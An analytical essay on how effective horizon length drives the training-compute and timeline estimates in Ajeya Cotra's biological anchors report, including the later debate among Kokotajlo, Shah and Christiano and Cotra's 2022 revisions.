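# The effective horizon length dispute over Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

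## How the report turns horizon length into a training-compute estimate

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report dated July 2020, while she was a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In it she tried to forecast when an AI project could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. She put the draft online that September with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not yet worked in all the feedback since July. In 2022 the research institute Epoch AI judged that the draft had probably strongly influenced the views of AI safety researchers.

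Much of the argument about the report concerns effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, and called this input her biggest source of uncertainty. By her published figures, the computation needed for training varies by a factor of about ten million across that range. Daniel Kokotajlo, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and other researchers and forecasters have disagreed about whether transformative AI needs much training on long horizons, or whether training mostly on short horizons, which takes less computation, would be enough. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

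### The question and the six anchors

Cotra wanted to know in which year a developer might be able to afford the computation for training a transformative model. She estimated separately how much computation the training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and when somebody could pay for that much. Nobody had trained such a model, so for the first estimate she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for biological quantities to compare with the training computation. She measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and wrote large numbers in the form 1e24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

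Cotra's six anchors are rival hypotheses about which quantity is the best guide to the computation needed for training. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about a thousand times the computation that one brain performs from birth to age 32, which gives a median of 1e27 FLOP. Under the evolution anchor, it takes as much as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. Under the genome anchor, the model needs about ten times as much computation to run as a brain does, but has only as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The median for this anchor is 3e33 FLOP.

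The other three, the neural network anchors, assume the same hypothetical model, with a parameter count in line with existing networks. They differ in how much experience it takes to judge a change to this model: seconds or minutes under the short horizon anchor, hours or days under the medium, and months or years under the long. Cotra had thought most deeply about these three anchors, and they account for most of her forecast.

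### What the horizon measures

Researchers train neural networks by making a very large number of small changes to the parameters and keeping to the direction that improves performance. Every change needs evidence. Cotra defined effective horizon length as the average amount of data it takes to establish, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change to the model helps or harms its performance. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, quote the definition together with her list of what lengthens the horizon:

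- The true measure of success is sparse, as in a game that yields a score only at the end.
- Trainers rely on a substitute signal that is noisy or biased.
- The consequences of an action take a long time to play out.
- Chance affects the outcome, so that one good result proves little.
- Some inputs are rare but matter a great deal, and a model may process an enormous amount of ordinary data before it meets one.

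Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, therefore tends to have longer horizons than learning to predict text, though horizons vary widely within each kind.

The report measures horizon length in subjective seconds. A subjective second corresponds to one second of human experience, however fast the hardware runs. Epoch AI explains that people read three or four words a second, so for a language model, a subjective second is the time the model takes to process that many words. A subjective year could pass in a few hours on fast machines, but it would still require a year's worth of computation.

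Effective horizon length can differ from the length of the task. Cotra gave the example of a model that answers customer service calls. The calls last a few minutes, but she guessed that the horizon would be much shorter, because much of the training consists of learning to produce sensible English, where a single word can be enough to show whether a change to the model helped. Karnofsky makes the same point about writing essays. A model that has had a million tries at writing the next sentence might write a whole essay by repeating that step, without having had a million tries at essays.

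### The formula

The horizon enters the estimate through a product:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Cotra centred her estimate of F on 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, because human designs may be less efficient than natural ones. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.

P is the number of parameters. Existing networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass through the network, and Cotra estimated that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough to match human speed. From the resulting range she chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which makes P about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

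K and α describe how the need for data grows with model size. The central values are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With P at 3e14 parameters, training requires 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 effective horizons, or separate data points. This is about 6.5e14, or about two data points per parameter. Since α is below 1, a model with ten times the parameters needs only about six times as many data points. It also takes ten times as much computation to run on each one, so training it takes roughly sixty times as much computation.

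The estimated training compute is proportional to the horizon length H, so doubling the horizon doubles the compute. Later experiments tested this proportionality. At the central values, the other factors multiply to 1e16 × 6.5e14, or 6.5e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon.

Cotra worked through one small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one subjective hour (3,600 seconds), 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters, and estimated that training would take 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, which would give about 4e26 FLOP. Her result can be reproduced by using the 3 billion parameters she assumed.

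### The three bands

Cotra divided the range of H, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, into three bands. Within each band she spread her probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The bottom of the range is close to the shortest-horizon problems that researchers were already solving in 2020. The top, 32 years, is longer than a human in the ancestral environment needed to grow up and reproduce.

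| Anchor | Range of H | Median H | Experience needed in training | F × H × K × P^α at the median | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 650 million subjective years | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1e6 seconds (about 12 days) | 8.8 hours | 650 billion subjective years | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 seconds (about 32 years) | about 1 year | 650 trillion subjective years | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP |

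For comparison, Cotra put the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band. This looks like a slip, because 8.8 hours is the median of the medium band. A band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months and span four and a half orders of magnitude, whereas she gives a median of one year and a span of three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts the lower end at 1e6 seconds, as in the table.

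The products in the table exceed the published medians by factors of about 20, 7 and 2. Cotra combined probability distributions for each input rather than multiplying central values, so her medians are the midpoints of wide distributions. About a tenth of the short-horizon distribution fell on amounts of computation that she later ruled out or judged less likely, because companies could already afford them and had not produced transformative AI.

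The published medians are spaced a little oddly. If the three anchors differ only in H, moving from one band to the next should shift the whole distribution, including the median, by exactly three orders of magnitude. Cotra's medians are about three and a half orders apart, while those Epoch AI gives for the same anchors (1e32, 3e34 and 1e37) are about two and a half orders apart. Rounding may fully explain both discrepancies, since medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would fit the formula and lie between the two sets. In that case, horizon length moves the typical estimate by six orders of magnitude, rather than the roughly seven between Cotra's lowest and highest medians.

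### From FLOP to dates

Cotra turned the compute requirement into a year by projecting how much a developer would spend on one training run, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how much better algorithms would lower the requirement. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's assumptions. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years, reach $100 billion around 2040, and eventually be capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which would grow by 3% a year. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Epoch AI adds that she expected the price to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

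Cotra varied the pace of algorithmic progress by anchor, because a compute requirement that is already low has less room to fall. The short horizon requirement halves every three years and can fall by at most two orders of magnitude. The medium and long horizon requirements halve every two years and can fall by at most three and four orders of magnitude, respectively.

The trends in spending, hardware and algorithms are all exponential, so even an enormous increase in the compute requirement adds only a modest number of years. Spending contributes about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, hardware 0.12, and algorithms between 0.10 and 0.15. The total is roughly 0.4 a year, or one order of magnitude every two and a half years. A horizon a million times longer raises the requirement by six orders of magnitude, which takes about fifteen years to cover at that pace.

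The pace does not last, because the ceilings begin to bind. A rough calculation, with 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 (a figure that Cotra called optimistic) and a US GDP of $21 trillion in that year, gives these dates for her published medians:

| Anchor | Year the median becomes affordable | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Requirement after algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2036 | $29 billion | 8e18 | 2.5e29 FLOP |
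| Medium horizon | 2044 | $430 billion | 8e19 | 3e31 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 2063 | $750 billion | 1.5e22 | 1e34 FLOP |

Choosing the long band instead of the short one delays the date when the median training run becomes affordable by about 27 years. Moving from short to medium adds eight years and moving from medium to long adds nineteen, although both steps multiply the required FLOP by the same factor. The second step takes longer because spending has reached its ceiling by the mid-2040s and can then grow only as fast as the economy. If Cotra had allowed the long horizon anchor only two orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement, as she did for the short one, its median would not become affordable before 2100. The difference is therefore decades rather than centuries as much because of the growth assumptions as because of the logarithm.

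Cotra based her own forecast on the full distributions for all six anchors, which she weighted, rather than on single medians. According to Hadshar, her best-guess inputs gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded this to a median date of 2050, and in 2022 moved the median to 2040.

Forecasters also disagree about how many years each order of magnitude of training compute adds to the timeline. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected much slower growth than Cotra did. Their median answers had spending on the largest run doubling every 8.4 years and the price of computation halving every 4.1. Hadshar put these answers into Cotra's model, left her distribution of training requirements unchanged, and got a median of about 2090. But Cotra seems to have underestimated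 the yearly growth of effective compute, the measure that combines these trends, according to a comparison with data from 2020 to 2025 cited in the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. With faster growth, the same disagreement about H changes the forecast by fewer years. At one order of magnitude a year instead of 0.4, a millionfold difference in H comes to six years.

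## Choosing the horizon length of a transformative task

Cotra took most of the inputs to her formula from estimates of the brain or experiments on existing networks, but she had neither for the horizon length of a transformative task. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly, so she had to reason from what a transformative model would need to do.

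Cotra described the problem to Filan as deciding what counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft plays for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. Someone working on a hard math problem may spend an hour on it before checking the answer at the back of the book. An animal lives for years, and in evolution the only feedback is whether it reproduced.

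### The argument from learning and evolution

Cotra's case for a long horizon runs as follows:

1. A single model that transforms the economy must learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does.
2. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, learns far less efficiently than that and is not on track to catch up soon.
3. Training must therefore produce a model that has its own, better way of learning. Researchers call this meta-learning.
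4. Natural selection made animals efficient learners over many generations, each lasting months or years.
5. It may therefore take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

She called this a "naive" default. It takes only the length of a single trial from evolution. The much larger claim that training needs as much computation as evolution performed is part of her evolution anchor.

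The opening premise depends on what Cotra meant by "transformative". To qualify, a model trained in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024. She thought it could do so by substituting for workers across much of the economy, or by speeding up research on some other powerful technology. In both cases it would have to do work that its training data had not covered. She thought models could be useful without this ability, and expected short-horizon training with 2020 methods to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work. She also told Filan that a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could.

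*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also objects to horizons of years, on the grounds that most human projects take less than a year or split into parts that do, and that an AI laboratory can do valuable work even if its average employee leaves within a year. This is a good reason to doubt that one worker must stay on a task for years, but a weaker reason to doubt that the worker must learn efficiently, since every new employee has to learn the job.

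Gradient descent appears to need far more experience than people do to learn a game. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft model, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's model for the battle game Dota trained on 7,000, while professional players need a few years. Part of this gap reflects what human players already have from evolution and childhood. Cotra argued that gradient descent is less efficient because it applies the same update rule to every data point, whereas people use reasoning and rules of thumb to decide what to conclude from a particular experience. Decades of use had not made gradient descent dramatically more efficient, and she doubted that researchers would design a replacement by hand.

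If both premises hold, they imply some form of meta-learning but no particular way of training for it. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Cotra gave this limited weight because a person would understand most of the tasks from the description alone and finish them in under a minute.

To support the step from evolution, Cotra pointed to animals that learn things their ancestors never encountered, such as dogs that learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects evolution as a guide to AI training because developers do not search over learning procedures by running each candidate from scratch for billions of learning steps before making one adjustment. Pope was disputing a different forecast, but his objection also applies here. If training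 does not work that way, the length of a generation is a poor guide to it. Cotra could answer that she was describing what training might have to become.

The last step seems the weakest. Natural selection tests a behaviour over a generation, but a test may need much less time than that. If a crow can learn to open a box in ten minutes, an experimenter can see this in ten minutes, while natural selection can favour the ability only when the crow breeds. Cotra herself observed, when discussing the evolution anchor, that fitness in nature is a noisy signal and that designers could build cleaner tests of the behaviour they want. On this view, a task has a horizon of months only if the skill takes months to learn and early progress is a poor guide to the outcome. That might be true of learning to do original research, but it probably isn't true of learning to use new office software.

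Cotra also had a reason unrelated to evolution to expect longer horizons. She told Filan that in 2015, models learning Atari games gave weight only to about the next seven seconds, and that by 2020 the figure for Dota and StarCraft was five to ten minutes (her report puts Dota at about two). She expected the trend to continue as researchers moved to harder and more realistic tasks, though even ten minutes is within her short band.

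### The video-game example

If efficient learning requires long-horizon training, that might explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. Cotra checked this with her video-game example, for which she estimated a cost of $200 million. She set the horizon at an hour because people need a few hours to play a new game well, and she guessed that the model would have to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size.

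With 3e9 parameters, the number of data points is 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10. Each is an hour of play, which makes roughly 7 million subjective years in all. At 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, the computation is then

**3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25 FLOP**

Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had spent $200 million on something with so little commercial value. With a horizon of one second instead of an hour, the same model would have cost about $65,000, and cost would have been a weaker explanation for why nobody had built it. She made a similar argument against the genome anchor. If training had to find only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, the game-learning model would have cost two or three million dollars, and researchers had already tried meta-learning in various ways without producing a model that capable.

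This is suggestive at best, because a result can be missing for many reasons. But size alone does not seem to explain it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, almost sixty times as many as the example assumes, so by Cotra's reckoning it was big enough and lacked only training in learning over an hour.

A later correction to the scaling formula barely changes the example. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* notes that research in 2022 put the exponent at 1 instead of 0.8, meaning data should grow in proportion to parameters. The game-learning model already gets about 22 data points per parameter, while the transformative model gets about two. Giving the transformative model the same ratio would multiply its training computation by ten.

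Cotra described to Filan an experiment that would influence her view. Researchers would train a model on many levels of a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which good players may need an hour for a level and get no score until they solve it. If the training compute is consistent with a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour, her method holds up. If it is much lower, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons, whatever the model had learned internally.

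### Reasons for a shorter horizon

Taken literally, long-horizon training would be odd. Cotra imagined a population of agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Alternatively, a model might spend subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a human judged the result. Training would finish in a reasonable time only if the hardware ran the model far faster than human speed. Cotra gave several reasons why developers might avoid training models this way.

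People can often recognise a good action long before its consequences arrive. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth, so children can learn to brush without experiencing tooth decay. Developers can reward a model for steps that human overseers approve of, or train it to imitate experts. If judging behaviour takes fewer parameters than producing it, a small reward model could learn from a modest number of human judgements and then supply the feedback for training a much larger model. The method depends on overseers knowing which immediate actions lead to good results.

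Long reasoning may also break into short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of simpler judgements. Cotra suggested training a model on the short steps, running many of them in sequence to reach a decision, and then training the model to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a board-game program, learned essentially this way.

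Some short-horizon skills may carry over to longer horizons. A large model trained on sums of increasing length might well discover the rules of arithmetic, since those are the most natural way to get all the sums right. It could then add numbers far longer than any in its training. Humans are a loose precedent, because they plan over periods much longer than the generations in which they evolved.

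Other long-horizon behaviours could be so simple that a few examples are enough to learn them. Cotra gives the example of a simulated body that earns its reward only by moving left for 10,000 time steps. Controlling the limbs is complicated, but feedback comes quickly, so the model can learn it from many one-step examples. It needs only a few 10,000-step examples to learn to keep going left. With N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M), so a million short examples and ten long ones average about 1.1 steps. She saw something similar in OpenAI's Dota model, which had a horizon of about two but beat humans at a game of about 20 minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

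Finally, much valuable work comes in episodes of hours or days. Venture capitalists investigate one company after another, and lawyers, doctors and security specialists also spend much of their time on new problems. A model that handled such episodes could add a lot of value while people maintained the long-term relationships. When a decision's results take years to appear, the model may need to run only at the start, while a simulation that uses less compute works out the rest.

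Cotra expected these methods to take years of engineering, and thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate forecast would shift probability towards short horizons over time.

### Averaging over a mixture

A transformative model would presumably learn some things over seconds and others over months. Effective horizon length is an average over all of them, and Cotra had heard three views on what that average would be.

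In one view, most of the training is short-horizon. The model learns most of the concepts it needs by predicting what comes next, and a little fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) adds the rest, so the average horizon length stays near the short end of the range.

In another, **long-horizon training dominates**, because a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must consist of long episodes, especially episodes of learning a complex skill. Even a much smaller share greatly raises the average horizon. If 0.1% of samples last a year (about 31.6 million seconds) and the rest last one second, the average is about 31,600 seconds, or 8.8 hours, which is the median of Cotra's medium band. The one-second samples make up 99.9% of the data but use only about 0.003% of the computation. The average falls below 1,000 seconds only if fewer than one sample in 31,000 lasts a year.

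One guess at the share of data points that need long horizons is based on the genome. Cotra suggested that its small size might indicate how little there is to learn over years. By her scaling formula, a genome-sized model of 750 million parameters requires about 2e10 data points, or one in 30,000 of those that the full transformative model needs. If those 2e10 data points each last five years and the rest are short, the average horizon is about an hour and a half.

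The remaining view is that **the number of samples falls exponentially** as episodes get longer, because skills learned on short episodes transfer imperfectly to longer ones. A share q of the samples lasts one second, a share q of the remainder lasts ten seconds, and so on. The share at 10^n seconds is q(1−q)^n for n from 0 to 8, and the rest last 10^9 seconds, about 32 years. Cotra gave the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the same sum gives the other rows.

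| q | Share of samples lasting 32 years | Effective horizon length | Share of computation spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 11% |

Each step up in length multiplies the computation per sample by ten and the number of samples by 1−q. At q = 0.9 these effects cancel, so every timescale takes about the same amount of computation. At lower values of q, the longest samples take the most. The whole medium band corresponds to values of q between about 0.54 and 0.80, and nobody had a measurement precise enough to place q within a range that narrow.

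### Cotra's weights

Cotra settled the matter by judgement. She first put the chance that the long horizon anchor or something cheaper would be enough, given the methods of 2020, at about 80%, and said she could see how someone might put it closer to a third. Out of the 80% she gave 20% to the short horizon anchor, 30% to the medium, 10% to the genome anchor and 5% to the lifetime anchor. That left 15% for the long horizon anchor. The evolution anchor got 10%, and she reserved the last 10% for the possibility that training would take more computation than any anchor implies. (Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* has the short and long weights the other way round.)

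Cotra thought the medium band most likely because she started from a horizon of months or years and then allowed for ways to shorten it. Shortening it by two or three orders of magnitude, which leads to the medium band, seemed more plausible to her than the five or six needed to reach the short band. Her 30% for the medium band therefore depends heavily on the evolutionary starting point. Someone who started from the minutes-long horizons of existing game-playing models would have less reason to favour the medium band.

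Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about the weights on the anchors. Weighting all six equally, or only the three neural network anchors equally, gave a similar median date, but weighting all six equally considerably changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. When she began the investigation, she was most drawn to the view that long-horizon training dominates, but by the time she assigned the weights, she was very uncertain which of the three views was right.

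## Whether short-horizon pretraining can replace long-horizon training

Daniel Kokotajlo was much less torn than Cotra between the three views, and favoured the one in which most training is short-horizon. In a 2021 essay about birds, brains and planes, he argued that her report gave too much weight to the possibility that AI needs a special ingredient besides larger models and more training. In the comments, he and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked out what they disagreed about.

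GPT-3 impressed Kokotajlo because it had learned a lot despite being small compared with a brain, trained only on text and limited to a very short horizon. He thought a larger model trained on more than text might do transformative work even if its horizon stayed short. He added that human brains seem to have a horizon of about a second, since they update constantly. The average horizon can also stay short when training includes a little practice at making plans and carrying them out over days.

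### Task horizon and model horizon

Shah called the phrase "horizon length of GPT-3" a type error because he considered horizon length a property of a task, not of a model or learning procedure. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at once, about seven minutes of reading. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 146 million stretches of that length, so Shah was not surprised that it did well on some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens.

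By Cotra's scaling formula, 146 million data points are enough to train a model with only about 1.5 million parameters. If GPT-3 handled long passages better than a model that small could, most of that skill presumably came from predicting single tokens, as Kokotajlo suggested.

Kokotajlo also quoted the report's description of H as the number of subjective seconds per sample during training. Shah agreed that the wording fits this reading. He said the report mostly deals with a model that trains on a single transformative task, so the task and the training data have the same horizon. The two horizons differ when a model pretrains on one task and then learns another.

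But Shah thought a forecast needs the task-based meaning of H. Developers might use the same pretraining for a model that summarises documents and for one that works as a personal assistant, and a forecaster would still expect the summariser first. H is the only input to Cotra's formula that could plausibly differ between the two, since the scaling laws behind the other inputs come from easy tasks. If H is an average over mostly identical training data, the forecast doesn't account for an assistant's work being harder.

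Both meanings fit into one formula if the short and long samples have separate terms:

**Training FLOP = F × (S_short × H_short + S_long × H_task)**

S_short and S_long are the numbers of samples of each kind. Kokotajlo's horizon is the bracket divided by the total number of samples, and Shah's is H_task. The difficulty of a task then depends partly on S_long, the number of long samples that the model still needs after pretraining. Cotra's formula gives no value for S_long, because K × P^α is the number of samples for a model that starts from nothing. Shah was right that Kokotajlo's reading leaves a gap, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement to fill it. (The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, as in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).)

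Shah and Cotra were close on the practical question. Shah said that an important reason for the weight he gave to short horizons was that a model could be pretrained on them and then fine-tuned on a long task with little compute. He thought this was an important reason for Cotra too.

### The weights and the ten-year gap

Their weights on the three neural network anchors, next to Cotra's, were as follows. The remainder in each row went to other possibilities.

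| | Short | Medium | Long | Median year with all weight on short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 20% | 30% | 15% | not stated |
| Shah | 30% | 40% | 10% | 2041 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2031 |

Shah thought that about half of the difference between his weights and Kokotajlo's came from their disagreement over how likely a model trained only on text was to have developed general intelligence, in the sense that matters here, if it became very good at a wide range of benchmark tasks. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 25%, and Shah put it at about 15%. Shah suspected that Kokotajlo believed in a single underlying faculty of rationality, which Kokotajlo denied.

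The medians in the last column are more surprising than the weights. Shah and Kokotajlo each set the short horizon anchor to 100% in their own copies of Cotra's model. This moved Shah's median about ten years earlier, to 2041, but Kokotajlo's copy gave 2031. Their horizon settings were now the same, so the remaining ten-year difference must come from the other inputs, which both said they had changed, though not hugely. At Cotra's pace of roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, ten years corresponds to about four orders of magnitude, more than the step from the short band to the medium one. Kokotajlo wondered whether his other changes mattered more than he had thought.

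Kokotajlo had heard from several people that known algorithmic techniques could already make training a hundred or more times as efficient. Shah offered to bet ten to one that nobody would match GPT-3 for $1,000 within a year. Kokotajlo estimated that, under Cotra's assumptions, even a hundredfold improvement would not arrive until around 2037, but neither man would bet ten to one against it arriving by 2030.

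They were right to doubt Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress would be 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at 200%. Over ten years the difference comes to about 3.6 orders of magnitude, so an input she had given little thought mattered about as much as a choice between neighbouring horizon bands.

### How much long training a short average allows

With Cotra's central values, training takes about 6.5e14 samples. Suppose that one in a million of them, or about 650 million, lasts a subjective year and the rest last 32 seconds, the median of the short band. The year-long samples add about 32 seconds to the average sample length, so they only double the training compute.

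In a 2023 written dialogue hosted by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo proposed a similar mixture. He guessed that with 100 trillion data points of short-horizon pretraining, 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each would be enough, and perhaps fewer. If a short data point lasts one second, the long tasks take as much computation as the short ones, and the average horizon is about two seconds.

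Cotra's guess from the size of the genome, about 20 billion long samples, was more demanding, but at 12 days each they would only double the compute needed for short-horizon training. Kokotajlo's position therefore allows long-horizon training to use a significant amount of compute, but it requires pretraining to cut the number of long samples by a factor of somewhere between tens of thousands and millions. That requirement is a claim about how much learning transfers from one task to another.

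### The transfer calculation

Shah tried to estimate that saving in the comments on Cotra's draft, with a formula from an experiment on smaller models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared models trained from scratch on a fixed amount of data with models that had first trained on a large body of text. Without pretraining, larger and larger models eventually stop improving because they run short of data. With it they go on improving, though more slowly. For models that move from text to computer code, the relation is

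**D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38**

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the amount of additional fine-tuning data that the pretraining is worth. A larger model gets more out of pretraining, so it can manage with less fine-tuning data.

Shah assumed that the same relation would hold between a short-horizon pretraining task and a transformative task with a horizon seven orders of magnitude longer. He called this assumption "very questionable" and the whole calculation bogus. It went as follows:

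1. A model with 3e14 parameters needs 1e13 data points. If training it from scratch on short data points costs M, training it from scratch on the long ones costs 1e7 × M.
2. Developers make the model c times larger. It needs c^0.8 times as much pretraining data and c times as much computation on each data point, so pretraining costs c^1.8 × M.
3. Transfer has to supply nearly all of the 1e13 long data points. Setting D_T to 1e13 and N to 3e14 × c gives D_F ≈ 7.7e17 × c^−2.1.
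4. The total cost is then M × (c^1.8 + 7.7e11 × c^−2.1). It is lowest when the model is 1,163 times larger, at about 6e5 × M.

Pretraining reduces the compute needed to train the long-horizon model by a factor of about 16. Shah had expected a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude and didn't change his timelines much.

However, the last step seems to contain a mistake. A model that is c times larger also takes c times as much compute per data point in fine-tuning, and Shah's second term omits this factor. At c = 1,163, the model still needs about 2.8e11 long data points. With the factor included, training on them takes 3.3e8 × M in compute, more than thirty times as much as training the original model from scratch. The corrected total never falls below 4e7 × M for any c, so enlarging the model doesn't save compute. If the model stays at its original size, the relation implies that pretraining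 saves only about an eighth of the long data. If that model also needs 6.5e14 data points, as Cotra's central values imply, instead of Shah's 1e13, the saving is less than half a percent.

These figures extrapolate the relation far beyond the small models and fine-tuning sets it describes, so they are poor evidence that pretraining wouldn't help. Shah himself warned that different constants could wildly change the answer, and there is no obvious way to choose better ones. Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* found no simple universal law for transfer between arbitrary tasks. Performance on one task is a good guide to performance on a similar task, but when the tasks are very different, a lot depends on the details of the model and its training. Predicting text and running a year-long project are presumably very different, so neither Shah's factor of 16 nor the corrected result is very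 reliable.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Researchers had reported that a model pretrained on language could do well at completely different tasks, some not involving language, after they adjusted just 0.1% of its parameters. In the discussion thread *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, Kokotajlo asked whether this amounts to training a network a thousand times smaller, which would need about a thousandth of the data. Each data point would still take about 6 FLOP per parameter in the whole model, but there would be far fewer data points.

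Shah guessed that this was mostly right but mostly irrelevant to timelines, because developers would still have to do the pretraining. He also thought the adapted models were not very good, and that models several orders of magnitude smaller, trained from scratch, would probably match them. Using numbers he said he had made up, he suggested that to equal a model trained from scratch on the target task, developers might have to pretrain one a hundred times larger and then adjust 0.1% of it. Kokotajlo found this point especially convincing at first, but later in the thread he argued that the adapted models had performed comparably to full-size ones.

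Even on Kokotajlo's reading, adjusting 0.1% of the parameters doesn't reduce the data needed by enough. Since the exponent in Cotra's formula is 0.8, a network a thousand times smaller needs about 250 times less data. This leaves 2.6e12 long samples for the transformative model. If each lasts a year, the average horizon is about 35 hours, which is in the medium band. To get down to 650 million year-long samples, fine-tuning would have to be as easy as training a network with about ten million parameters from scratch. That much fine-tuning could be enough if the pretrained model already has the knowledge and skills and only has to learn to apply them over a longer period, but it seems far too little if the model must learn a new way of learning.

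### What a model can learn from short training

Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in late 2022. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Cotra's report grew partly out of discussions with him. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had argued to him that training needs about one round of feedback per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 100 billion rounds, so each would have to be short. Barak thought this almost contradicted the idea of AI with long-term goals.

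Christiano partly agreed. He expected AI to be worse at complex skills that trainers can evaluate only over long horizons. But language models trained only to predict the next token already understood quite a bit about how events unfold over long periods, including the later effects of different actions. He therefore expected that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable model to pursue long-horizon goals, though it would still lack any complex ability that hadn't helped it with prediction.

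Christiano thought that most planning is short-horizon thinking about long-horizon questions. A model fine-tuned slightly on final results would still take steps that people can follow, but it would choose them better and drop strategies that failed. Much longer training on final results could produce new kinds of behaviour, but might require a very large amount of computation. He thought it an "important and legitimate question" how much forming new concepts or coming to understand a subject deeply involves longer horizons.

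Christiano's comments support Kokotajlo on the pursuit of long-term goals, but they don't refute Cotra's main reason for long horizons. Much of what she meant by efficient learning is forming concepts and mastering a subject. Christiano was discussing how dangerous AI might become, so he did not estimate the number of long samples.

### Cotra's revisions

By August 2022 Cotra found short horizons considerably more plausible because she had changed her mind about what the first transformative model would have to do. She had seen little new evidence about how much compute long-horizon learning requires. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that nobody had shown that models could master complex new skills with much less compute than she had estimated, and that gradient descent had not become as efficient as human learning.

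The model Cotra had in mind would only have to automate most of the work of AI research and engineering, rather than almost everything a remote worker can do. If that made the field ten times faster, ten years of further work towards an AI scientist would take one year. Developers could train the model on an enormous amount of existing code. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. The first models could later help develop efficient learners. In Shah's terms, Cotra had chosen a different task with a shorter horizon.

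A commenter replied that computation, rather than human labour, may be what limits AI research. Recent records on difficult benchmarks had come from fairly simple techniques and massive computation, and automating the researchers would not supply more computation. If so, a model that writes code well might fall short of Cotra's lower bar, and there would again be reason to think a better learner is needed.

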